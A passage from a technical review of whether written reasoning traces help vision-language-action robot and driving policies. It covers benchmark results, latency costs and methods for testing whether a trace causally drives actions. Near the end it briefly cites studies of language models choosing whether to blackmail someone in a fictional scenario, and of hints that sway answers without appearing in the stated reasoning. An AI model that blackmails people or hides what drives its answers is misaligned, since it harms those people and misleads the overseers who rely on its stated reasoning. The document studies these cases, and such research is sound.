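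The traces helped most when the robot had to find an unfamiliar object or avoid an obstacle. With traces off, the policy tended to pick up the wrong thing or collide with something. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the arm hit a platform and a pot without a trace but rose high enough to clear them with one. The traces made no such difference on spatial instructions, perhaps because BridgeData contains so many tasks with "left" and "right" that the policy didn't need to spell the relation out. Single-task scores like these appear to rest on only six to twelve attempts each.

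The improvement comes with slower decisions. Full ECoT makes 1 to 1.2 decisions a second with optimised code on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The policies that skip the trace make more than 3.5, even on a cheaper RTX 4090 without the optimisation. On that card, ECoT makes 0.3 to 0.5.

### Why the simulator and the robot disagree

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in variety. LIBERO-90 has 90 tasks, every test instruction also occurs in training, and the traces for each task hardly change between episodes. A policy can absorb such traces into its weights and then doesn't need to write them out. BridgeData has thousands of tasks, and the robot tests add objects the policy has never handled. A policy that has memorised traces about carrots and spoons must still work out how to locate a new object, such as a mallet.

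This explanation fits the task scores, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. The simulated policy was deliberately trained on shortened traces, while the robot policy was trained without full traces only where labels happened to be missing. The robot policy may be worse at acting without a trace than a policy trained to do so, which would exaggerate the value of the trace on the robot. The simulator also supplied exact boxes and gripper positions, whereas other vision models estimated them for BridgeData, and exact labels may be easier to learn from. OpenVLA also has seven times as many parameters as MiniVLA and makes a new decision after every action rather than after every ten.

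Training OpenVLA on BridgeData with deliberate dropout would show how much accidental dropout matters. If the 17-point gap persisted, variety would be the more convincing explanation.

### What a score with the trace off can establish

Equal LIBERO scores with and without a trace show only that run-time reasoning was unnecessary for success on those tasks. The policy may still use a trace when it has one, so the result doesn't establish that the traces are decorative.

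In one LIBERO-90 task, the policy must put the red mug on the left plate. With the trace off, it has to identify the mug and the plate from the image and the instruction, but with the trace on, it might take both from the trace instead. The trace and the image agree, so the policy succeeds whichever it uses. If someone changed "left plate" to "right plate" in the trace, the arm might well go right. Dropout training gives some reason to expect this, since the policy spent much of its training predicting actions from traces. Only editing the trace can show whether the policy follows it.

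The robot result has the opposite limitation. Removing the traces lowered performance by 17 points, so their presence mattered. But deletion can't show whether the drop came from losing the meaning of the text, losing the extra tokens, or switching to an input format that the policy saw less often in training. Chen and colleagues tested filler tokens only in simulation, on policies trained with filler from the start, so that control can't rule out either of the last two explanations for the robot.

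Gains and losses on individual tasks can also cancel out in an overall score. On the robot, switching the traces off lowered the overall score but raised success on the watermelon task and on placing vegetables to the left or right of each other. With so few attempts, these gains may be noise, but they are a reason to compare policies task by task before concluding that a trace has no effect.

### Training on traces at a larger scale

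Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, asked the same question of a policy that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Its traces are very short. Given "put away the dishes", the model writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then predicts an action chunk from the observation and that subtask:

π(a, z | o, l) = π(z | o, l) · π(a | z, o)

The instruction l doesn't appear in the last factor, so it can influence the action only through the subtask z. Surprisingly, a version that trained on subtask prediction but skipped it at run time still came second only to the full model. Writing the subtask at run time helped, but training to predict it helped more than any of the other alternatives in the comparison.

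This is a little surprising after the weak co-training result in simulation, because π0.5 also learns subtask prediction as one task among many. Chen and colleagues offer a possible reason. They suggest that a small network with little data can learn reasoning and acting as separate skills, but that more tasks and more kinds of robot might force it to share what it learns between the two. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on data from other robots, web images and spoken guidance from human supervisors. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from something other than a mobile robot doing housework.

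*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* goes furthest in this direction. It labels five open robot datasets with traces, for a total of 978,743 trajectories, 2,592.5 hours of data and 226.3 million samples. In its policy, ERVLA, a vision-language model learns to write the traces, and a separate network generates continuous actions from that model's internal states. Reasoning dropout omits the whole trace with a probability of one half.

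Two further techniques tie the vision-language model's representations to movement. In an auxiliary "choice" branch, the model generates five candidate action chunks. Training reduces the error of the best candidate and teaches the model to estimate each candidate's error. "Knowledge truncation" prevents the action network from accessing the part of the model's internal state that belongs to these candidates, because the network might otherwise copy them instead of using the model's representation of the scene.

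The table compares ERVLA with versions that lack one component, again in per cent success. VLABench includes unfamiliar object categories, textures and indirect instructions.

| Version | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| ERVLA | 86.9 | 53.2 |
| No knowledge truncation | 84.7 | 47.2 |
| No traces in training | 70.8 | 40.9 |
| No choice branch | 61.9 | 39.2 |
| π0.5, for comparison | 85.5 | 48.1 |

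ERVLA generated no traces during these tests, so the 16 points it gained on LIBERO-Plus from trace labels came from training. The breakdown by type of shift supports this. The labels added 32.1 points when the arm started in a different pose, 22.1 with new backgrounds, 14.5 with altered instructions and 8.6 with a moved camera. As with DeepThinkVLA, the gains are not concentrated on altered instructions, where reasoning in words should help most. ERVLA's labels include the gripper's position and upcoming path, which may have helped the policy handle unusual starting poses.

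But the trace labels alone were not enough, and removing the choice branch hurt performance more than removing the traces. ERVLA also leads π0.5 by only 1.4 points on LIBERO-Plus. On a real robot the two were close overall, at 55% and 53%. The largest difference was on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", where ERVLA succeeded in 42% of attempts and π0.5 in 31%, a gap of about three attempts out of 25 per policy.

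ERVLA can write traces at run time, but *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* does not compare its scores with and without them. We can't tell from these results whether a policy with this much trace training would still gain from writing traces in an unfamiliar scene, as the ECoT policy did.

### When learning from traces does harm

Extra labels can also make a policy worse. The ERVLA team trained a simpler model to write one kind of label at a time and then its actions, and tested it on VLABench. When the labels came from replaying the simulator and were almost exact, gripper positions lowered success by 0.7 points and object boxes by 1.4. When the model first trained on BridgeData with automatically generated labels, the same two kinds of label lowered success by 5.6 and 6.1 points, from a baseline of 25.2%.

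The team calls this "CoT contamination". A detector's box can jump between two nearly identical frames, so the policy has to learn different answers for them. Reasoning dropout reduced the losses to 0.8 and 1.0 points. Dropout therefore saves time and also limits how much a policy learns from bad labels. The finding appears to conflict with the original ECoT results, where traces with detector-made boxes beat plans alone. But those traces combined the boxes with plans and movements, and combining all fields also raised the score in the ERVLA experiments.

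More trace data did not help the simpler model either. That model used plain autoregressive coupling, in which one network writes the trace and then the action tokens in a single stream. Pre-training on BridgeData changed its scores by at most 1.2 points. Adding three more datasets lowered its scores on every test below those with no pre-training, by 1.6 to 2.4 points on LIBERO and 2.2 to 3.6 on VLABench, even with dropout. ERVLA's scores rose steadily as the team added data. The team attributes the simpler model's decline to the single stream, where traces vary in length and any error in the text becomes part of the input for predicting the action. That is plausible, but the team did not repeat the comparison with the same robot data and no traces, so some of the decline could come from mixing different robots and cameras.

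The effect of adding traces also depends on the underlying vision-language model. On VLABench tasks like those in training, traces raised the success of a policy built on Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model in the comparison, from 24.8% to 40.8%. With PaliGemma-2-3B, the weakest, success fell from 26.8% to 15.4%.

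## How reasoning before acting can lower performance

The PaliGemma policy's 11-point loss shows that reasoning traces can do more harm than good. When a policy writes a trace before acting, an error in the text can lead to a wrong action, writing takes time, and the model may attend less to the image. A policy that learns from traces but never writes one at run time avoids these risks.

### How often a trace has to be right

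Suppose a policy succeeds at rate s_c when its trace is correct, s_w when its trace is wrong, and s_0 when it writes no trace. If a share q of its traces is correct, its success rate with reasoning is

q · s_c + (1 − q) · s_w

Reasoning pays when this is higher than s_0. As long as s_c is greater than s_w, that means

q > (s_0 − s_w) / (s_c − s_w)

A policy might succeed 80% of the time with a correct trace, 30% with a wrong one and 70% with none. The share of traces that must be correct for reasoning to break even is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.80. A correct trace raises the success rate by ten percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by forty, so it takes four correct traces to make up for one wrong one. If three out of four traces were correct, the policy would succeed 67.5% of the time, less than the 70% it achieves without them.

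The threshold rises quickly with s_0. With the other two rates unchanged, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time without a trace breaks even when 40% of its traces are correct. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time without one needs 90% of its traces to be correct, and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time or more can't gain at all. Traces that help a weak policy can therefore lower the success rate of a stronger one.

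Long tasks are harder still, because the policy writes many traces and one mistake may ruin the attempt. If each trace is correct 98% of the time, errors are independent and the policy can't recover from them, then all the traces will be correct 82% of the time in a task with ten traces, and only 67% of the time in a task with twenty. By the figures above, reasoning would barely help on the shorter task and would do harm on the longer one.

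In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report losses that fit this pattern. In their system, a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, operates a Unitree G1 humanoid one call at a time. Each call either measures the 3D position of points the model picks in the camera image or moves the body. They trained each version of the model twice, once on demonstrations with written reasoning and once on demonstrations without it, and tested both on two simulated benchmarks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

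| Training data | SIMPLE, no reasoning | SIMPLE, reasoning | HumanoidArena, no reasoning | HumanoidArena, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 3.3 | 8.3 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Five basic tasks | 51.1 | 47.2 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| SIMPLE tasks | 95.0 | 86.7 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 98.9 | 89.4 | 28.8 | 38.8 |

The drop from 98.9% to 89.4% is about four standard errors. Even if correct reasoning guaranteed success and wrong reasoning guaranteed failure, the reasoning would have to be right in 98.9% of episodes to match the score without it. On HumanoidArena, which none of the models trained on, the same model did ten points better with reasoning. But each of those scores comes from 80 episodes, so the gain is only 1.3 standard errors.

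Most failures with reasoning on SIMPLE began with a bad measurement. The model picked a point that wasn't on the object, such as a spot on the table behind it, and then calculated its next movements from that reading. In one case it concluded that a box was several times deeper than it was. It also made arithmetic errors with correct readings, or switched to the steps of a different task and carried them out. Reasoning helped with some grasps, because the model could often work out the right offset from a measured point.

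Lu and colleagues note that the programs that produced the demonstrations almost never made mistakes, so the model had no examples of noticing and correcting one. Ordinary training on traces has a similar gap, because the policy learns to predict actions given a reference trace but at run time has to use one it generated itself, which may be wrong.

A wrong trace does no damage if the policy ignores it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* replaced DeepThinkVLA's traces, in some cases with ones that named the opposite action, and the policy succeeded 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 86% with the original traces. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) emptied the same policy's traces, and success barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.7%. In terms of the formula, s_c and s_w were about equal. But Trinh and colleagues found that corrupting DeepThinkVLA's traces lowered performance, mainly on tasks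 where only language determines the goal.

### What a second's delay costs

A robot moving at v metres a second travels v/f metres between decisions if its policy makes f decisions a second. In Chen and colleagues' tests, full ECoT made roughly one decision a second at its fastest, compared with more than 3.5 for policies that skipped the reasoning trace. A gripper moving at 10 cm a second would travel about 10 cm between decisions at the slower rate and about 2.9 cm at the faster one. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 13.9 m at the slower rate and about 4.0 m at the faster one.

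In a still scene this may not matter, because the objects stay where they were while the arm waits. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set the target object in motion in four LIBERO tasks and added artificial delays to π0.5 and two other policies. With a plate moving at 10 cm a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds cut π0.5's success at putting a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a delay of 0.2 seconds changed success by only a few percentage points.

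Delay lowers performance in two ways. First, the target moves before the robot acts on what it saw. The plate moves 2 cm in 0.2 seconds, and the bowl has to land within a 3 cm zone around the plate's centre. An ECoT policy needs one second per decision, and the plate would move 10 cm in that time.

The robot may also have to stop while the model computes. At a delay of 0.2 seconds, these pauses cut π0.5's average approach speed by 34% when it had to drop a package into a moving basket. Wen and colleagues raised success on that task from 48.5% to 81.5% by letting the robot continue with earlier actions while the model computed, but this did not reliably restore success at precise placement. To deal with old observations, *DynamicVLA* (2026) discards outdated actions, which raised its success with moving objects from 39.72% to 47.06%.

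Some driving models take much longer. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) lists AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons in text, at 9.31 seconds per decision when it also writes its waypoints as text. A car at 50 km/h travels 129 m in that time. AutoVLA's fastest version takes 1.31 seconds, during which the car travels 18 m.

Delay can't explain most of the reported losses, however, because the usual tests don't penalise it. Objects in LIBERO stay still while the model reasons, and an open-loop driving test gives a path the same score however long it took to produce. These tests therefore understate how much reasoning can lower performance. Delay does matter on a real robot, and *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes ECoT's weak results there to both slow generation and errors that carry over from the reasoning text.

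### Whether text crowds out the image

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight vision-language models with versions of them trained to reason. None of the models controlled a robot. On all five benchmarks, the reasoning versions made more mistakes about what was in the image. They also had lower attention weights on the image, meaning they drew on it less, and these weights fell further as the reasoning got longer. Accuracy rose and then fell with longer reasoning, and it peaked at shorter lengths for perception questions than for maths questions.

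Attention is weak evidence, though. The weights always add up to one, so any added text takes some share from everything else. Lin and colleagues found that a driving model gave the image 18.0% of its attention when it wrote a trace before its command, and 30.2% when it gave the command first. Excluding attention to the model's own output, the image received 34% of the remainder with the trace first and 39% with the command first. Most of the drop therefore comes from the added text, and only a small part from a shift in attention between image and instruction.

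A model can give content a lot of attention without using it. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that π0.5 attended strongly to its instruction on LIBERO, but blocking this attention usually made little difference. Moving some of it to other tokens could even improve performance. Changing the image or text directly is a better test of whether the model uses it.

### Reasoning helped a weak driving model and hurt stronger ones

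Lin and colleagues, at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, did this as part of a broader study of reasoning in driving. Their models perform two tasks. In the navigation task, the model chooses a command, such as "turn right", to guide a car through an underground car park to the exit or the lift. In the path task, it receives an instruction like "Park near the silver SUV ahead" and outputs five waypoints. Both tests are open loop, with about 5,000 examples for navigation and 16,000 for the path task.

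The team started from three training stages of one architecture. The pre-aligned model had only learned to connect image features to a language model. The general driving model had also trained on public driving data, and the object-specific model had then learned traffic signs and markings. The table compares versions trained with and without traces. F1 combines precision and recall as a percentage, and ADE is in metres.

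| Starting model | F1, no reasoning | F1, reasoning | ADE, no reasoning | ADE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-aligned | 63.73 | 68.89 | 2.23 | 1.95 |
| General driving | 70.40 | 69.13 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| Object-specific | 73.49 | 72.14 | 1.82 | 1.83 |

Reasoning raised the weakest model's F1 by 5.2 points and lowered the other two by 1.3 and 1.4. Lin and colleagues think that text compensates for poor internal representations and becomes a bottleneck once the model can read the scene directly. A simpler explanation, based on the break-even condition, is that performance with reasoning improved too little to keep up with performance without it. From the weakest model to the strongest, F1 rose by almost ten points without reasoning but by just over three with it.

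Better traces removed the loss. The original traces contained an average of 4.2 irrelevant items each, such as zone labels, and 85% of them included general safety advice. In the improved version, rules determined the decision from the relevant signs, and a language model turned that logic into a short text. These traces were about 42% shorter and had almost no irrelevant content. With them, the object-specific model reached an F1 of 73.85 and an ADE of 1.74 m, both better than without reasoning. So at least part of the harm came from the original traces rather than from reasoning before acting.

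### The trace set the command but barely moved the path

Lin and colleagues then replaced the object-specific model's traces while leaving the image and the weights alone.

| Trace | Navigation F1 | Path ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 |
| Fixed text that ignores the scene | 11.84 | 2.00 |
| The model's own, with directions reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 |

For navigation, the fixed text described a right-turn exit sign and ended with "turn right", whatever the camera showed, and F1 fell by 60 points. For paths, the fixed text described a silver SUV and called for steering towards the right-front, but the average error rose by only 17 cm.

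The team added the reversed traces to check whether the model was merely copying words like "turn right", and they conclude that it was following the reasoning instead. But the reversal changed exactly the words that a copying model would copy, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that the scene description, which still largely matched the image, was not enough to keep the command correct once the conclusion was wrong. A model could easily learn to rely on the conclusion, because the original training traces end by stating the command that the model then has to output.

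The trace can't determine a path in the same way. "Right-front" gives a rough direction, but not how far to go or how sharply to turn, so the model has to get the waypoints from the image. The instruction also already names the target. In one example path from the paper, the car ends up 11.7 m ahead and 1.5 m to the right, and the mirror image of that path is 1.5 m away on average. Reversing the direction words in the traces raised the average error by only 5 cm, so probably few paths changed sides. This may be partly because many of the path traces contained no direction words to reverse.

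Two measures in the study put numbers on this difference. Let a* be the correct action, õ a black frame in place of the image, and z̃ meaningless padding of the same length as the trace:

c_v = log π(a* | o, l) − log π(a* | õ, l)

c_r = log π(a* | z, o, l) − log π(a* | z̃, o, l)

The visual contribution c_v is how much the image raises the log-probability of the correct action, and the reasoning contribution c_r is how much the trace's content raises it. Zero means the input made no difference, and a negative value means it made the correct action less likely.

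When the model reasoned first, c_r was 1.81 for navigation and c_v was 0.25. Assuming natural logarithms, the trace made the correct command about six times as likely, and the image made it 1.3 times as likely. For paths, c_r was 0.09 and c_v was 0.48. This agrees with the replacement experiments. But the command may still depend heavily on the image when c_v is low, because the model wrote the trace from the image. If the trace is kept when the frame is blacked out, c_v measures only the image's direct effect on the command and misses its effect through the trace. The formula omits the trace, so it doesn't show whether the trace was kept.

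### Acting first and explaining afterwards

If writing a reasoning trace before the action lowers performance, one solution is to train the model on the same traces but have it write each one after the action. Lin and colleagues call this "decide-then-explain". They tested the idea in driving and with OpenVLA on LIBERO-90.

| Order | Navigation F1 | Path ADE (m) | LIBERO-90 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
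| No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 | 62.0 |
| Reasoning first | 72.14 | 1.83 | 67.1 |
| Action first | 74.50 | 1.80 | 69.2 |

Acting first had the best score in all three columns. It can also be much faster, because the model can stop as soon as it has produced the action. A driving trace averages 130 tokens and a command takes three, so the team estimates a 44-fold speed-up for driving, and 26-fold for the robot arm. These estimates leave out the time needed to process the image. By the same calculation, ECoT's traces of about 350 tokens should make it 51 times slower than a policy without them. Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller gap when they ran both on the same graphics card. ECoT made at most 0.5 decisions a second and the policies without traces made more than 3.5, a gap of at least seven times. Their card was slower than the one on which ECoT made one decision a second.

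### How well the conclusion holds up

Lin and colleagues conclude that capable policies should learn from traces but not act on them, but the differences behind this advice are small. The path errors in the last table differ by at most 3 cm. With 5,000 examples, a score near 72% has a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone. Comparisons between the models are more precise than this because they were tested on the same examples, but the stated standard deviation of 0.10 points is too small to include sampling error.

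The LIBERO-90 result is weaker. Each policy made 900 attempts, so the 2.1-point lead for acting first is about 19 attempts, which is less than one standard error. The 62.0% for OpenVLA without reasoning comes from an earlier release by other researchers, so it isn't a matched control. Reasoning first also beat that baseline, so there is no sign that reasoning did harm on the robot arm. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, a policy that reasoned first and one that skipped its reasoning trace scored almost the same.

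Changing the order also changes what the model learns. A model that reasons first is trained to predict the action with a correct trace in its input. The trace often contains the answer, so the model may get little practice at working out the action from the image, which a model that acts first has to learn. The difference in their performance could therefore come from training, even if reading a trace at run time did no harm.

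One experiment in the study avoids this problem by training a hybrid model on an equal mix of both orders, then running the same weights each way. The model's F1 was 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it acted first. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model's own traces made its actions worse. The abstract also mentions a test in which a model trained only to reason first has to act first, but the results tables have no row for it.

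The contribution measures add less evidence than they seem to. When the action comes first, c_r is zero by construction, because there is no trace yet for the padding to replace. According to the introduction, such cases should count as not applicable, but the tables list them as 0.00. The rise in c_v for navigation from 0.25 to 1.27 is a real measurement, but some rise is to be expected once the image is the only source of information about the scene.

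It is also unclear how far the advice applies to better traces. Reasoning first with the improved traces gave an ADE of 1.74 m, lower than the 1.80 m for acting first with the original traces. The paper reports no result for acting first with the improved traces, which would be the fair comparison.

Others can't easily repeat the driving experiments because the data are proprietary. Both driving tasks also need only a single decision from what the camera shows, whereas Google DeepMind found that thinking helped with long instructions, where a robot has to keep track of several steps. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

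Their finding that reasoning helps weak models and hurts strong ones has a counterexample too. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports that on VLABench, traces helped the strongest vision-language model and hurt the weakest. The break-even condition allows for both results. A stronger model does better without a trace, which raises the threshold, but it may also write more accurate traces, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

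### Easy scenes, hard scenes and other remedies

A policy could also reason only when it needs to. In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark by whether the car was near a road boundary and whether another object might affect it. Models that reasoned did better than models that didn't when one or both conditions held, but worse when neither did.

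Across all scenes, reasoning raised the average score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, from 83.3 to 86.2 out of 100. After reinforcement learning, the gap was smaller, with scores of 88.3 without reasoning and 88.9 with it. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites this work as evidence that reasoning in text can hinder planning, which is true of the simple scenes but not of the average. In one simple scene, the reasoning model classified an oncoming vehicle 40 m away as critical and selected a change to the right lane. Its path then left the drivable area.

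Luo and colleagues trained a model to choose whether to reason in each scene. It reasons in 96% of the hardest scenes and 16% of the simplest, and scores 90.3 overall. Even in the simplest scenes, where it rarely reasons, it beats the model that never reasons by 2.2 points. Choosing when to reason therefore can't account for the whole gain, and some of it probably comes from differences in training.

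*DeepThinkVLA* attributes much of the drop in performance to how policies generate their actions. Using the same decoder to generate text and actions one token at a time lowered success by 4.2 points, so the paper's policy generates only the text that way and predicts all the actions in parallel. Lin and colleagues' models use a single token-by-token decoder, so their losses may not carry over to policies that predict actions in parallel. But changing the decoder wasn't enough when the robot's actions had different physical effects from those in training. A policy with supervised traces then lost 32.0 points, and one without reasoning lost 31.6. To address this, the paper adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the trace and the actions together when the task succeeds.

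## How to test whether a reasoning trace changes the action

An experimenter has to change the reasoning trace and see what the robot does, because a success rate can't show whether the policy's actions depend on the trace.

Researchers first developed such tests for language models, and Nguyen and colleagues draw on two papers from 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues changed the input by adding cues that favoured a particular answer. The cues shifted answers by up to 36% without appearing in the reasoning.

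Language-model tests often count how many answers change when the reasoning trace is edited. A robot's action is usually a list of continuous numbers, and almost any edit to the trace can alter them slightly. Robot experiments therefore need controls that separate the effect of changing the trace's meaning from the effect of changing only its wording.

### Running the test

1. Confirm that the policy takes its trace as an input when it chooses an action, and that the trace contains a decision specific to the scene. Manalu and colleagues left out the driving policy Impromptu because it fills in a fixed planning template.
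2. Choose scenes where more than one action is possible. Save the image, the instruction and any other input, such as the car's speed.
3. Run the policy with a fixed random seed, and save its trace and its action.
4. Replace the trace and generate the action again with the same weights, inputs and seed.
5. Measure how far the action moved, and in which direction.

Many policies produce actions by gradually refining random noise, so two runs on identical inputs can differ if their random seeds differ. Manalu and colleagues use three seeds and compare actions only within the same scene and seed.

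Step 4 is easy to get wrong because a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the results from the old trace remain in memory, the policy can still use them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had the Alpamayo policies process the substitute text from scratch and recompute these results.

### What each replacement rules out

Most replacements change several things at once, so one is rarely enough.

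| Replacement | What changes | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own trace, unaltered | Nothing | That the replacement procedure itself moves the action |
| Paraphrase | Wording | That any new wording would have the same effect |
| Deletion | Meaning, length and format | That the policy acts the same without text |
| Filler of equal length | Meaning, but not length | That a shorter input explains the effect of deletion |
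| Shuffled words | Word order | That the effect depends on coherent sentences |
| Trace from another episode | Scene and decision, but not style | That any fluent trace will do |
| Inversion of one claim | One fact or decision | That this claim has no influence |
| Truncation | Everything after a chosen point | That the action depends on the later steps |
| Correct trace in place of a wrong one | The error | That text can disturb the action but not repair it |

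The own-trace control, which puts the model's own trace back, comes first because a fault in the procedure would affect every other comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found exactly zero difference across 24 such experiments. But in a closed-loop test, a car given its own trace had travelled 0.6 m less than usual after 5.9 seconds, with a 95% interval for the difference that just reached zero. Closed-loop tests therefore need repeated runs even when the procedure is sound.

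Trinh and colleagues' procedure accidentally doubled the markers around each trace. In the one state they checked, reinserting the policy's own trace changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. They did not measure the effect on success, so the sizes of their results are less certain than the directions. Edited images need a similar control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has an image editor reproduce a picture with no requested changes, to see what the editor alters anyway.

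Deleting the trace or replacing it with filler can give the policy an unfamiliar input. If both change the action, the policy depends on having something in that position, but not necessarily on the meaning of the original text. Shuffled text still contains words like "left", which may be all the policy uses. If shuffling doesn't change the action, word order doesn't matter, but testing whether the words matter requires changing them.

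A trace from another episode is informative only if it calls for a different action. Manalu and colleagues use one language model to write edits and another, from a different family, to label the decision in each text. The labels record whether the car should go left, straight or right, and whether it should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. The team can use them to select sentences from other scenes that call for a different action, and to check that an edit has changed the decision in the text.

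An inversion should change a claim everywhere it occurs, because changing only some mentions makes the trace contradict itself. The new claim should also be possible in the scene. Trinh and colleagues drew replacement names from a pool that mostly contained objects absent from the scene, so if the robot didn't act on a new name, the reason may be that the object wasn't there.

After truncating a trace, an experimenter can make the policy act at once or let it finish writing, in which case it may write the missing content again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this in language models by regenerating the text until a deleted idea no longer reappeared. Traces can also repeat information. If two sentences both name the stove, deleting only one may not change the action, while deleting both would. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* acknowledges that its step-by-step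 method may miss some causal pathways.

The last replacement in the table tests whether a person could fix the robot's behaviour by editing its trace. Swapping a wrong trace for a correct one both removes an error and supplies the right information. Trinh and colleagues note that running the policy with an empty trace would separate these two effects.

### Three measures of the effect

Let A(z) be the action the policy produces with trace z when everything else stays fixed. Let z be the policy's own trace, z′ the edited one and f filler of the same length. With d as a measure of distance between actions, such as ADE, the three quantities are:

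Total effect: T = d(A(z′), A(z))

Content effect: C = d(A(z′), A(z)) − d(A(f), A(z))

Directed movement: M = u · (A(z′) − A(z))

Here u is a unit vector in the direction the new content implies. M is positive when the action shifts in that direction, negative when it shifts the opposite way, and near zero when it shifts sideways or not at all. When the edit changes which object the trace names, M is replaced by how much more often the robot reaches for the newly named object.

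The total effect T can't be negative, so it will always be positive for a policy that reacts slightly to any rewording. The content effect C corrects for this by subtracting the response to filler, but filler also removes the original meaning. If a policy depends on its trace so much that filler disrupts it badly, C can be negative even though the content matters. Manalu and colleagues instead subtract the response to a paraphrase, which preserves the meaning and isolates sensitivity to wording. Reporting both versions is safest because they measure different things.

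A large C with an M near zero means new content disturbs the policy without steering it. Only a reliably positive M is enough to meet the definition of a causal trace.

### Direct and mediated effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into a mediated effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which doesn't. Here the instruction can be the cause, the trace the mediator, and task success the outcome.

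Let l be the correct instruction and l* a wrong one. Z(l) is the trace the policy writes when its instruction is l, and Y(l, z) is its success rate at the original task with instruction l and trace z. Then:

Total effect of the instruction = Y(l, Z(l)) − Y(l*, Z(l*))

Mediated effect = Y(l*, Z(l)) − Y(l*, Z(l*))

Direct effect = Y(l, Z(l)) − Y(l*, Z(l))

The mediated and direct effects add up to the total effect. Both include the term Y(l*, Z(l)), which pairs the wrong instruction with the trace from the correct one. This pairing can't occur in an ordinary run, so an experimenter has to generate the trace under the correct instruction and insert it into a run with the wrong one.

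Trinh and colleagues ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, and the correct trace recovered just over half of the lost success. Their original plan described the result as mediation, but after review they described it more narrowly, as what the trace restores while the instruction disagrees with it. The narrower description is sensible because part of the remaining loss could come from the conflict between the trace and the instruction, which doesn't arise in normal use.

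The split also depends on which instruction stays fixed. One could measure the mediated effect under the correct instruction instead, as Y(l, Z(l)) − Y(l, Z(l*)). The two versions will differ if the trace has more influence under one instruction than the other, so it's best to report all four combinations of instruction and trace.

A reasoning trace can carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a language model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For 40 questions, they picked a trace that led to the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model tended to give the hinted answer, so the hint's effect passed through the text. A robot's trace could likewise cause its action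 without stating what led the policy to write that trace.

### Unnatural traces can mislead

An edited trace may be unlike anything the policy would write. For example, Trinh and colleagues' swap produced "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." A policy's response to such a sentence may reveal little about how it uses normal traces.

Macar and colleagues tested this with language models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect on the decision. The effects were much larger when the team selected sentences with the intended meaning from what the model itself generated at that point, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely.

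Editing a trace may stop a model from relying on it, even if the model would have relied on the unedited version. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers and changed a digit in its working. The next result followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time on average. When the model could continue writing, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases the team inspected. The team also made the change inside the network instead of in the text. At one step of the working, the model mostly followed changes to its middle layers but not to earlier or later ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect a faulty step and the model then finds the answer another way.

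Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found the opposite bias. They had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six made-up facts and state each step. When they rewrote a step, the model gave the answer implied by the new step in 88.2% of cases. Activation patching at the same step, which copies in internal activations from another run, changed the answer as predicted in only 76.9% of cases. The gap was widest on the shortest chains.

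The tasks may explain the disagreement. GPT-OSS-20B can often add two numbers without its written working, so it can detect a wrong digit and recover. Qwen3-4B could only get the made-up facts from its prompt, and looking them up again may be harder than continuing from the altered step. Text edits can therefore understate or overstate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. Patching is also an imperfect standard, because it cuts off part of a word when the two versions differ in length.

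Many robot policies act as soon as the trace ends, so they cannot write a correction, but they can still discount text that conflicts with the image. As a precaution, experimenters can sample many traces from the policy and use one that makes the desired claim. If the policy never writes such a trace, they can compare a minimal edit with a trace from another episode. A result that holds for both is less likely to come from odd wording.

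### When the image or the instruction already has the answer

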